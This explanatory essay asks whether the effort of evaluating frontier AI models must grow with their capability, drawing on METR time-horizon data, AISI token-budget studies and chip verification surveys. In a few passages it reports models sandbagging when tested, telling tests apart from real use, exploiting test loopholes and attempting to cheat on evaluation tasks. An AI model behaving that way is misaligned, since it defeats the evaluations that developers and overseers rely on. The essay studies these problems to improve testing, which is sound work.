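# Whether the effort of evaluating AI models must grow with their capability, as chip verification effort did

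## What is being compared, and how growth in effort can be measured

An evaluation of an AI model is an organised attempt to find out what the model can do and how it behaves. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic evaluate each new frontier model (a model among the most capable of its time) before releasing it, and often invite outside testers to do the same. The results help developers decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. An evaluation is adequate if it is good enough to support these decisions. Evaluation effort is the money, computing, expert hours and calendar time that testers spend on an evaluation.

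AI models have grown much more capable from year to year, and it is an open question whether the effort of evaluating them adequately must grow too. Chip makers have faced a similar question for decades, as their designs grew from thousands of transistors to many billions. They check each design before manufacturing it, so their record is one example of how checking effort changes as a product grows.

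### What testers do with a model

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems. It tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of conceptual reasoning. It did not try to judge the model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends.

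METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the steps in another kind of test. Staff connect the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and carries out its actions, and adjust the set-up on a few practice tasks so that flaws in it do not hide the model's real ability. Testers call this work elicitation. Staff then launch six independent runs on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory that takes a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people have to review the runs in which the model may have cheated. That excludes building the tasks, which is often the larger job. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) gives 10% as an example of the share of total effort spent running evaluations.

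All of this concerns capability, which is distinct from a model's behavioural tendencies, or propensities. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, under which a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates propensity with a simple test item in which a model chooses between 10 dollars for certain, 30 dollars with 50% probability, and 500 dollars with 1% probability. The expected values are 10, 15 and 5 dollars, but a model that can calculate them correctly may still pick any of the three, because the choice also depends on its appetite for risk. In the paper's experiments, models with similar capabilities performed differently on tasks because their propensities differed.

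Testers have put far more work into measuring capability than propensity. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model for programming, compares the model with human experts on several capability tests but includes only one assessment of propensity, on honesty. The imbalance matters for estimates of effort because the two are measured differently. One success is enough to show that a capability exists, though a failure may only mean that the testers did not elicit it. A tendency can depend on the circumstances, so testers must choose which ones to try. The two also interfere with each other. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes experiments in which models underperformed when tested. This behaviour, which the report calls sandbagging, defeats any capability test that assumes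 the model is trying.

### What engineers do with a chip

Functional verification means checking, mostly before manufacture, that a chip design does what its specification says. Engineers write the design as code, simulate it on large numbers of inputs, compare its outputs with those of a reference model, and prove some of its properties mathematically. If a serious fault survives into the manufactured chip, the company may need a respin, which is another manufacturing round to correct it. First-silicon success is the share of projects whose first manufactured version can go into production without a respin. It is a rough check on whether the industry's verification effort was adequate.

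AI developers publish documents on how a model should behave, but nobody writes down in advance everything it will be able to do. An evaluator therefore has to discover part of what needs checking, whereas a chip verification engineer compares a design with a list of requirements. This difference is a reason to treat the chip record as a guide to how evaluation effort might grow, but to be cautious about applying its numbers to AI.

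### The growth exponent

A convenient way to state the question is to suppose that effort follows a power of capability:

E = k × C^b

Here E is evaluation effort, C is capability, k is a constant and b is the growth exponent. Suppose an adequate evaluation of today's model costs $1 million, and a later model is 16 times as capable.

- With an exponent of 1, effort grows in proportion, and the later evaluation costs 16 million dollars.
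- With an exponent of 0.5, effort grows with the square root of capability, and the cost is 4 million dollars.
- With an exponent of 0, the cost stays at 1 million dollars.

Two observations are enough to estimate b crudely, by dividing the logarithm of the factor by which effort grew by the logarithm of the factor by which capability grew. If effort triples while capability rises ninefold, b is 0.5.

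The formula describes the effort that adequate evaluation needs, but records usually show only the effort people made. If a developer's effort stays flat while its evaluations get worse, the observed exponent is 0 and the true one is higher. Chip companies can check for this by looking at first-silicon success. AI developers have no agreed equivalent, so an exponent estimated from their recorded effort is best read as a lower bound wherever there are signs that evaluation quality has declined.

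A total can also hide its parts. Suppose that 90% of the effort is fixed and the other 10% grows in proportion to capability. When capability has risen 16-fold, total effort is 2.5 times its old level, which looks like an exponent of about 0.33. After a further 16-fold rise effort is 26.5 times the original, and the exponent over that second stretch alone is 0.85. The fastest-growing component dominates in the end, even if it began as a minor expense, and for this reason it makes sense to estimate the components one by one:

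- the computing that a model uses while it attempts tasks, up to its token budget (the most text it may process and produce on one task);
- the expert labour of writing tasks and of measuring how skilled people do on them;
- the number of trials, which matters most when the failure in question is rare;
- grading, by people or by other models;
- precautions against cheating and against a model's recognising that it is in a test, along with the containment of models that could do damage during one;
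- the questions themselves, since a model that comes close to a dangerous ability may call for tests that nobody needed before.

### Task length as a measure of capability

A chip's transistor count is an imperfect measure of how hard the design is to verify, but transistors are easy to count, and doubling the number has a definite meaning. AI capability, by contrast, has no natural unit. A score of 80% on a test does not represent twice the ability of 40%, and tests also saturate, meaning that models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) deals with saturation by statistically combining many tests into one index. The index helps to rank models over long periods, but it has no natural zero, so a rise from 100 to 120 cannot be treated as 20% growth in capability when calculating an exponent.

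The usual stand-in is the length of the tasks that a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced the time horizon: the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR first estimates how long each task in its suite, mainly software work, takes an expert. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which in simplified form is

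p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The horizon measures difficulty and has nothing to do with how long the model itself works, since models usually finish much faster than people. Nor does it mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, as METR reports, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

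In revised estimates published in January 2026, METR put the horizon of GPT-4 (2023) at about 3.5 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The horizon's growth rate depends on the period measured. The annual rates below are calculated from METR's doubling times.

| Models from | Horizon doubles every | Yearly growth in horizon, and in effort if b = 1 | Yearly growth in effort if b = 0.5 |
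|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17-fold | 4.1-fold |

Bengio and colleagues estimate that the cost of developing a leading model has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. For the middle row of the table, evaluation's share of that cost would stay constant at an exponent of about 0.65, rise at a higher exponent and fall at a lower one.

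The most recent measurements in the series are the least reliable. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons. The correction cut some of them by up to 20%, and METR noted that results become more sensitive to modelling choices as the task suite saturates. In May, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat.

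METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. It also reports that the update finds some capabilities still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. The same account gives a doubling time of about four months for the earlier chart, close to the middle row of the table.

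Statistical noise in the horizon estimates has a limited effect on the exponent, which depends on the logarithm of the horizon. If effort had grown tenfold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the exponent would be 0.51 at METR's central estimate for the newer model and between 0.43 and 0.59 across its confidence interval. The choice of tasks can change the exponent more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than on METR's tests, and that the gap is widening. If the length of real tasks that models can handle had grown only tenfold over the same period, the same tenfold growth in effort would give an exponent of 1. Any exponent based on task length therefore applies only to well-specified, mostly technical tasks with checkable answers.

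### Why the exponent matters for stepwise release

Iterative deployment means releasing models in succession and using what developers learn from each release to correct the next. Each release needs an adequate evaluation, and the time available for it depends on how soon the next model arrives. If effort must grow in proportion to capability, developers will have to spend much more on evaluation, release less often or leave more problems to be discovered after release. If effort can stay roughly fixed, they can keep their present pace without lowering the quality of their testing.

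The interval between models may be getting shorter. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's findings that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, and that the company completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors) infers that each cycle leaves less time to verify a model before it helps build the next. Outsiders can check only part of the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

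### Claims that testing is falling behind

In November 2024, Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for governments and developers, described an "evals gap", claiming that the quality and quantity of evaluations needed for rigorous safety statements could outpace what is available. It gave two reasons that bear directly on the exponent. First, a more capable model can do more things, so evaluations must cover more. People use GPT-4 for far more than they used GPT-2, for example. Second, each evaluation becomes more complex. Question-and-answer tests once covered most of what mattered, but agents use tools to work through a task in many steps, and testing them requires elaborate tasks that take longer to build and run. Apollo reported that a single high-quality suite can occupy a small research team for months.

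The argument makes an exponent of 0 hard to defend if testers keep working as they did in 2024. But it gives no rate, and is as consistent with an exponent of 0.2 as with an exponent of 1. The number of uses may also overstate the growth in testing, since one test can inform judgements about many related uses. Apollo, which conducts evaluations itself, was calling for more money for the field and thought enough people, money and time could close the gap. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has a similar worry and asks for evaluations hard enough to "resist saturation even as capabilities advance".

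Bengio and colleagues use the similar phrase "evaluation gap" for a different problem, which is that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the world. They also judge that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. This gap could persist even if tests were plentiful. In one study they cite, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so running the same benchmarks more often would not have revealed the problem.

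## How verification effort grew as chips became more complex

Simple mathematics suggests that the effort of verifying a chip will rise at least as fast as its size. A chip stores information in memory elements, each holding a 0 or a 1, so a design with n of them can be in up to 2^n states. Ten elements allow 1,024 states, and twenty allow just over a million. A fault may appear in only one of them. ITRS's *Design* (2001), a chapter of the chip industry's shared technology roadmap, pointed out that a chip with twice the transistors is likely to have twice the memory elements, which roughly squares the number of states. Transistor counts already grow exponentially, so in the worst case the number of states grows doubly exponentially. The chapter warned that verification would halt progress in the industry without major breakthroughs.

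In practice, engineers never check every state of a chip. Their simulations reach only a small sample, and a proof about one part of the chip can cover many states at once. If effort had to be proportional to the number of states, it would grow faster than any fixed power of chip size, so no growth exponent could describe it. ITRS also observed that transistor counts "correlate only vaguely" with the difficulty of verification. Engineers could not verify some designs with fewer than a hundred memory elements by any known method of proof, but could easily verify others with thousands.

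### Why transistors differ in cost

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Moore's Law v. Verification Complexity*, the IBM engineer Baumgartner (2008) examined how chip makers use the extra transistors and found that these uses often don't make verification harder. Moving an existing component onto the chip, such as a cache (a small, fast memory), adds transistors but nothing new to check. Making a memory deeper usually adds little verification work, because most of the design is not affected by its depth.

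IBM's POWER4 processor had two cores and its POWER7 had eight, but the extra cores did not add to the work of checking individual components, because engineers who have verified one core have verified its copies. They still have to check how the cores work together, which can get harder as more of them run at once. IBM's experience with POWER7 suggests that this extra work can be large. According to *POWER7* (Schubert, 2009), better simulation, faster hardware and formal proof had been enough to keep up with earlier designs, but IBM judged that such incremental improvements would not be enough by themselves for its first high-end eight-core chip.

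Widening the data that a chip handles can be cheap or very expensive. If a circuit only moves data from one place to another, engineers can sometimes check it one bit at a time, and the work grows no faster than the width. Arithmetic is harder. Baumgartner's example is a unit that computes A × B + C on floating-point numbers, which a chip stores as a string of digits and an exponent that places the point. The optimised hardware took 15,000 lines of design code, and the reference model only 500. Proving directly that the two always give the same answer was beyond any computer, so engineers divided the problem into cases:

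1. They split it by the difference between the exponent of A × B and the exponent of C, which determines how far the unit must shift one number before adding it to the other.
2. Where the two numbers nearly cancel, the result can begin with a run of zeros that the unit has to shift away. There they split the problem again, by the size of that shift.
3. They proved each case separately with binary decision diagrams, a compact way of representing a logic function that lets a program compare two circuits on all inputs at once.

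For double precision (64-bit numbers), this split gave about 585 cases, all of which the method could handle. For quadruple precision (128 bits), it gave about 1,244, none of which the method could handle because each case had also grown. The case count therefore understates the growth in effort. Doubling the width only slightly more than doubled the number of cases, which alone would give a manageable-looking exponent of about 1.1. Extremely small numbers, which chips store in a special format, required a further split, and with it the number of cases rose about a thousandfold from double to quadruple precision.

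Techniques for making a chip faster also differ in how much they complicate verification. Verification software can automatically undo some of them, such as adding duplicate logic or moving memory elements to balance delays. It generally cannot undo more sophisticated ones, such as executing instructions out of order or starting work on an instruction before it is clear whether the result will be needed. Baumgartner described some of these techniques as huge causes of verification complexity, and they don't necessarily use many transistors. Two chips with the same number of transistors can therefore need very different amounts of checking, and an exponent based on transistor counts is an average over the mix of features the industry happened to build.

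### Engineers per project

The best long record of human effort comes from surveys of chip projects from 2007 onwards, which Siemens, a seller of verification software, publishes with the Wilson Research Group. *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020) gives the average peak number of engineers on a project. In 2007 the averages were 4.8 verification engineers and 7.8 design engineers. By 2014 they were 11.0 and 10.1, and in 2020 they were 11.4 and 10.3.

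Siemens' *Part 8*, an instalment of its report on the 2022 survey, puts growth between 2007 and 2022 at 6.2% a year for verification engineers and 2.7% a year for designers. Over fifteen years these rates compound to factors of about 2.5 and 1.5. A doubling every two years would multiply the transistor count by about 181 over the same period, so the growth exponent for verification headcount is

b = ln(2.47) / ln(181) ≈ 0.17

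If verification headcount had grown in proportion to design size (an exponent of 1), the average project would have needed about 870 verification engineers by 2022, but it had about 12. Headcount grew much more slowly than size because engineers described designs at a higher level of abstraction, reused blocks they had already checked and had better tools.

The growth was uneven. Siemens' *Part 8* on the 2014 survey reports that the number of verification engineers grew 12.8% a year between 2007 and 2014, against 3.7% for designers. That gives an exponent of about 0.34 for those seven years. From 2014 to 2022 headcount hardly changed, and the exponent was about 0.03. The early surge may have been a correction. *The Weather Report*, a Semiconductor Engineering article on the 2018 survey, takes it as a sign that the industry had underestimated the job, and says that growing complexity then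 forced companies to improve their methods.

The main weakness in this calculation is the transistor figure, which comes from Moore's law rather than from the surveyed designs. If the average surveyed design had grown only 20-fold, the exponent would be 0.30. The average design may have grown more slowly than the largest chips, because many respondents work on small ones. The share working on designs of fewer than 500,000 gates (basic logic circuits made of a few transistors each) rose from 18% in 2014 to 29% in 2018, mainly because of sensor chips for cars and connected devices. Small projects need few verification engineers, so their growing share could have held down the average number of engineers per project while teams on large chips kept growing.

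Comparing projects within a single year avoids this problem. In the 2020 survey, designs below 1 million gates had an average of 4.7 verification engineers, designs of 1 million to 80 million gates had 8.3, and designs above 80 million gates had 17.6. Any design in the top group is more than 80 times as large as any in the bottom group, but the average team was 3.7 times as large. The exponent is therefore below 0.30, and it is about 0.19 if typical designs in the two groups differ by a factor of 1,000. Improvements in tools over time cannot explain the low figure, because everyone had access to the same generation of tools. Larger projects may still have used more of the expensive ones.

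Counting only verification engineers leaves out the designers, who spent 49% of their time on verification in 2022. If they had spent the same share in 2007, total verification labour would have about doubled by 2022, and the exponent would fall to about 0.14. Peak headcount also doesn't account for how long projects lasted, which affects the total labour they used.

The average also understates the verification effort on the most demanding projects. In 2001, ITRS reported two or three verification engineers for every designer on the most complex designs. By 2022, Siemens found that five to one was not unusual for processors, although the industry average was about one to one. Frontier AI models are closer to leading processors than to sensor chips, in that each is among the most complex products of its kind, so the industry average may be too optimistic a guide to them.

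Verification's share of project time has been much steadier. The median was 50% in 2007 and 55% in 2010, according to Siemens' *Part 4*, on the 2010 survey. The average then stayed between 53% and 57% in the four surveys from 2014 to 2020. Foster found no credible study behind the figure engineers often repeat, that verification takes 70% of a project's effort, when he looked for its origin. The steady share shows that verification did not crowd out design, but the effort spent on both could still have grown.

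### Machine time and cost

Headcount doesn't include the computation used for verification, which may have grown much faster. Software simulates a chip by calculating its signals at each tick of the chip's clock. Simulating a fixed number of ticks takes computation roughly proportional to the design's size. If a larger chip also has more functions to test, it needs more ticks, so computation grows faster than design size, with an exponent above 1.

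SiCortex (2007), a supercomputer maker, reported using 230 years of computing time to simulate 2.1 hours of one of its chips running, so simulation was about a million times slower than the chip. The servers cost $250,000, which was small compared with the design budgets of the time. ITRS had put those at tens of millions of dollars for many chips. Engineers found 1,300 critical bugs before manufacture, and the few that remained in the finished chip all had workarounds.

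Counts of simulated cycles from different companies cannot support an exponent for the growth of verification effort, because the apparent growth comes mostly from comparing different kinds of machine. By the end of its Pentium 4 project, in 1999, Intel was simulating 5 to 6 billion cycles a week in software. Cadence reports that the chip designer ARM later ran about a trillion cycles a week, around 180 times as many, on one of Cadence's emulators (special hardware that imitates a chip design and runs far faster than software simulation). But Intel had already run trillions of cycles on emulators, at 300,000 cycles a second, for its first Pentium, which went on sale in 1993.

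Companies turn to emulators more as designs grow. Foster's report, *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study*, explains that software simulation used to speed up automatically as processors ran at higher frequencies. Once frequencies levelled off, simulation could no longer keep pace with large designs that include processors and software. Spending on emulators has still risen slowly. Semiconductor Engineering cites a market forecast of $376 million for 2018, with growth of 7.6% a year after that. If transistor counts grow 41% a year, spending grows roughly as the transistor count raised to the power 0.21. This figure comes from a forecast for the whole market, and it measures money rather than computation, which can grow faster than spending because the chips in the verifying machines improve too. Baumgartner pointed out that this improvement only helps so much, because engineers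 always have to verify tomorrow's chip on today's computers.

Estimates of total cost give higher exponents. ITRS modelled the cost of designing a reference chip for a handheld computer, including verification. It estimated 15 million dollars in 2001, and its *Design* (2003) raised the estimate to 20 million. If transistor counts doubled in those two years, the exponent was 0.42. ITRS also estimated what the chip would have cost if design tools and methods had not improved since 1993. That estimate rose from 342 million to 630 million dollars, an exponent of 0.88. The gap between the two exponents roughly measures how much of the growth better methods absorbed. Both exponents deserve less weight than the headcounts because they come from a model, cover only two years and include design as well as verification.

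Siemens' *Out of the verification crisis* goes further and claims that verification complexity grows at a significantly greater rate than Moore's law. It cites the consultancy IBS's estimates of verification cost for successive generations of chips, and the headcount surveys. The headcounts do not support the claim if it is about labour, since they grew much more slowly than transistor counts. The claim may still be true of the underlying problem, with better methods reducing the labour needed. Siemens sells such methods, so it has a commercial interest in describing the problem as a crisis.

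| Measure of effort | Growth in effort | Growth in size | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification engineers per project, 2007–2022 | 2.5-fold | 181-fold (Moore's law) | 0.17 |
| The same, 2007–2014 | 2.3-fold | 11-fold (Moore's law) | 0.34 |
| The same, 2014–2022 | 1.1-fold | 16-fold (Moore's law) | 0.03 |
| Verification engineers, largest against smallest designs in 2020 | 3.7-fold | more than 80-fold (surveyed designs) | below 0.30 |
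| Emulator spending, yearly forecast from 2018 | 1.08-fold | 1.4-fold (Moore's law) | 0.21 |
| Modelled design cost, 2001–2003 | 1.3-fold | 2-fold (Moore's law) | 0.42 |
| The same, without better tools since 1993 | 1.8-fold | 2-fold (Moore's law) | 0.88 |

### Whether the effort was enough

A low exponent is good news only if the chips still worked. For most of the period, results were poor but stable. The number of manufacturing rounds per project did not rise between 2012 and 2020, although designs became more complex, and about 32% of projects achieved first-silicon success in 2020. About two-thirds of projects finished behind schedule in both 2012 and 2020. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes this stability as a sign that the industry's ability to verify designs rose with their complexity.

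First-silicon success then fell sharply. Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) put it at 14%, the lowest in two decades. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a post by Foster, gives the 2024 figure as 14.4% and reports a further fall to 5% in 2026. Most projects in the 2026 survey were again late, and verification still took about half of project time.

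The fall from 32% to 14.4% is hard to interpret because Siemens changed how it recruited respondents. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that until 2022 the survey recruited from industry lists, including members of Siemens' own training site. From 2024 it used a commercial sample provider and screened people for relevant experience. This brought in more people responsible for whole systems, who may see failures that a specialist in one block would not. Siemens now advises against treating results from before and after the change as measurements of the same population. This account conflicts with Siemens' 2024 report, which says that year's sample came from industry lists.

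The fall from 14.4% to 5% is better evidence because both figures come from the newer method. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on the kind of chip discussed here and the rest on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer configures after manufacture. With 320 answers, the sampling error on a result of 5% is typically no more than about 2.4 percentage points in either direction, so it is unlikely to explain the drop. However, an unusually large number of people skipped certain questions in 2024, and the 2026 survey drew more people from projects on processors and AI accelerators. Those chips are among the hardest to verify, so some of the fall may come from a change in who answered.

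First-silicon success is also a demanding measure, because a single serious fault is enough for a project to fail it. If serious faults occur independently and an average of λ per project survive verification, the chance that none survives is e^(−λ). A success rate of 14.4% then corresponds to an average of 1.9 surviving faults per project, and a rate of 5% to 3.0. In this simple model, surviving faults rose by about 55% in two years, while Moore's law would have doubled the number of transistors. Engineers could therefore have been catching a larger share of faults than before, even though far fewer chips worked first time. By the same arithmetic, engineers had to keep reducing the number of surviving faults per transistor during the years when the success rate was stable, because designs were growing.

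Foster does not attribute the decline to any single cause, such as a shortage of engineers, inadequate methods, schedule pressure, larger designs or too little automation, because he thinks the data do not support so simple an explanation. He thinks the complexity of chips has changed in kind. Recent chips combine many processors with accelerators and embedded software, and they have to meet safety and security requirements that older chips did not. Even if each block is correct and passes its own checks, the product can fail when hardware, software and power management interact under real working conditions. Logic faults remain a major reason for respins, but respondents also report faults in firmware (the software built into a device), safety features, security, power and timing. Foster therefore asks whether what engineers must verify has expanded faster than the traditional definition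 of verification.

Foster's reading fits the evidence, but he acknowledges that the surveys cannot establish it. Several features of chip projects changed at the same time, and nobody has separated their effects. If he is right, adding engineers to the existing checks would help less than the headcount exponent implies, because the missing checks were ones no team was responsible for. New tools have not yet reversed the trend. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants report using AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated into their work.

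The chip record therefore contradicts the premise that human verification effort has to grow in proportion to chip size. From 2007 to about 2020, human effort grew roughly as chip size to the power of 0.15 to 0.3, and that was enough to keep about a third of projects working first time, a modest standard. It is doubtful that this is still enough. Headcount had been nearly flat for years before the share of projects working first time fell, so the low exponent since 2014 may partly reflect checking that companies needed but did not do. The record of machine effort is too thin to give a reliable exponent, and computation could well have grown in proportion to chip size or faster.

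## The computing cost of running an evaluation

Chip makers left only a thin record of their machine time, but AI testers can count the computing they use quite exactly. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and developers charge by the token. The cost of running a test is roughly

cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

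Testers choose the number of tasks and attempts. The number of tokens each attempt uses depends on the model and the task, and the price per token depends mostly on the model.

### Why a fixed token budget understates newer models

A token budget keeps tests affordable, and it did little harm while models got stuck early, because a larger budget mostly raised the cost. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, explains that earlier models lost track of their work and failed to recover from mistakes.

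That appears to have changed in late 2025, at least for cybersecurity. AISI and the security company Irregular tested models on private hacking tasks with unusually large token budgets, and recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the normal size. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks.

Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. At that rate, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. A developer who tested this model only at 2 million tokens would conclude that it nearly always fails.

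In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in other fields. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. Each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In five of the ten attempts, software told the model whether its answer was right. When an attempt outgrew the model's working memory, software replaced the earlier part with a summary.

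| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3, from the top of the usual range |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3, from the top of the usual range |
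| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software results look weak because some testers already use large budgets. AISI reports elsewhere a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens, so most of the benefit comes within the range that testers already use. The FrontierMath figure is fragile because it is based on twelve problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means each model solved between one and two more problems on average.

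On HealthBench, more computing made almost no difference. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget 625 times as large added a third of a point. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and a model giving medical advice has no such check. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious, because their scaffold or the automated grader could also be the cause.

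More computing can even lower a model's score. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, compared models at different reasoning-effort settings and found that higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs. This doesn't contradict the AISI results, because their models were from 2025 or earlier and telling a model to think harder is different from letting it keep working. But testers can't assume that the highest setting gives the best score.

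McFadyen and colleagues also compared newer models with older ones on six benchmarks (the five above and a set of hacking tasks). Newer models solved a larger share of the tasks on all six, solved tasks more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens per solved task on four. The gains in the share of tasks solved tended to be largest on hard tasks. These are the most likely to need long attempts, so a fixed budget understates a new model's ability more than an old one's.

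### How tokens grow with task length

The best estimate of how quickly budgets must grow comes from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later study from 2026. It covers 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking tasks from AISI. For each task, AISI took the fewest tokens that any model had needed to succeed and compared this with the time a skilled person would take. The relationship is a power law,

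tokens = a × (human time)^c

with c between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. When the task is twice as long, a successful attempt needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the time horizon for 80% success from about 2 hours to about 14. The larger budget also made the measured trend in time horizons over the past year about 60% steeper.

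If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, and the tokens needed for the longest task a model can do grow by a factor of 4.3 (8^0.7) to 8. In a suite with equal numbers of tasks at each length, where each length is double the one before, the longest tasks use 38% to 50% of all the tokens, so the total grows at about the same rate as the tokens for those tasks. At constant prices, the growth exponent for computing is therefore about 0.7 to 1.0. This is far above the 0.15 to 0.3 for human effort in chip verification and closer to the exponent of roughly 1 for the computing needed to simulate a larger chip.

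This range is provisional because AISI has tested the relationship only on software and hacking, individual tasks scatter widely around the trend, and human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. AISI described the detailed analysis as forthcoming. Using the cheapest success may also make the exponent look too high, because many models can solve a short task but only a few can solve a long one, so the cheapest success on a short task is likely to be very cheap. The token limits in the original tests have the opposite effect, because they remove successes that would have been expensive.

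Some of AISI's own figures imply faster growth. By its rule of thumb, an agent uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. A 40-hour week is 40 times as long as an hour, so a thousandfold rise in tokens would mean an exponent of about 1.9. The horizon result is also steeper than the fitted law, since a token budget 20 times as large gave a horizon only 7 times as long, an exponent of 1.5. AISI also cites MirrorCode, a test by the research institute Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on that test to make progress that would have taken an engineer weeks.

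In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research separates two reasons why models use more computing. One is that longer tasks take more work for models and people alike, so the model's cost stays at about the same fraction of the human cost. The other is that a model can spend more relative to a person on the same task, and Redwood expects diminishing returns from this. In its example, a model past the point of easy gains might need eight times the computing to double its horizon.

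Raising the budget of an existing model from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens probably involves some of this second kind of spending. A new model can do longer tasks before returns diminish, so it can do them at the old fraction of human cost. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came from this shift. If so, the tokens needed for the longest task grow roughly in proportion to its length, which is at the top of AISI's range. If testers instead had to keep using more tokens to reach longer horizons, at the 1.5 exponent, token use would grow about 25-fold a year. Redwood drew its curves with invented data to illustrate the idea, so they don't show which kind of growth dominates.

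A model's attempt at a task currently costs a small fraction of what a human's would, at least for hacking. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost AISI about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. If an attempt at The Last Ones cost $60, and an expert charged $100 an hour for the 20 hours they would need, the model would cost 3% as much as the expert. This is a rough figure for one task, and testers also pay for failed attempts.

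A stronger model can also use fewer tokens. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark for laying out analogue circuits, compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with GLM-5.3, a weaker open-weight model (one that anyone can download). Astra scored 0.75 on average with 11.2 million tokens per task, and GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. Savings like this reduce the computing needed to repeat an old test, but they help less with the tests that a new model makes necessary, because those contain longer tasks.

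### Falling prices and rising bills

Falling prices might cancel out the growth in tokens. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) studied the cost of running three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time. They then estimated how the price of achieving a given score changed, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

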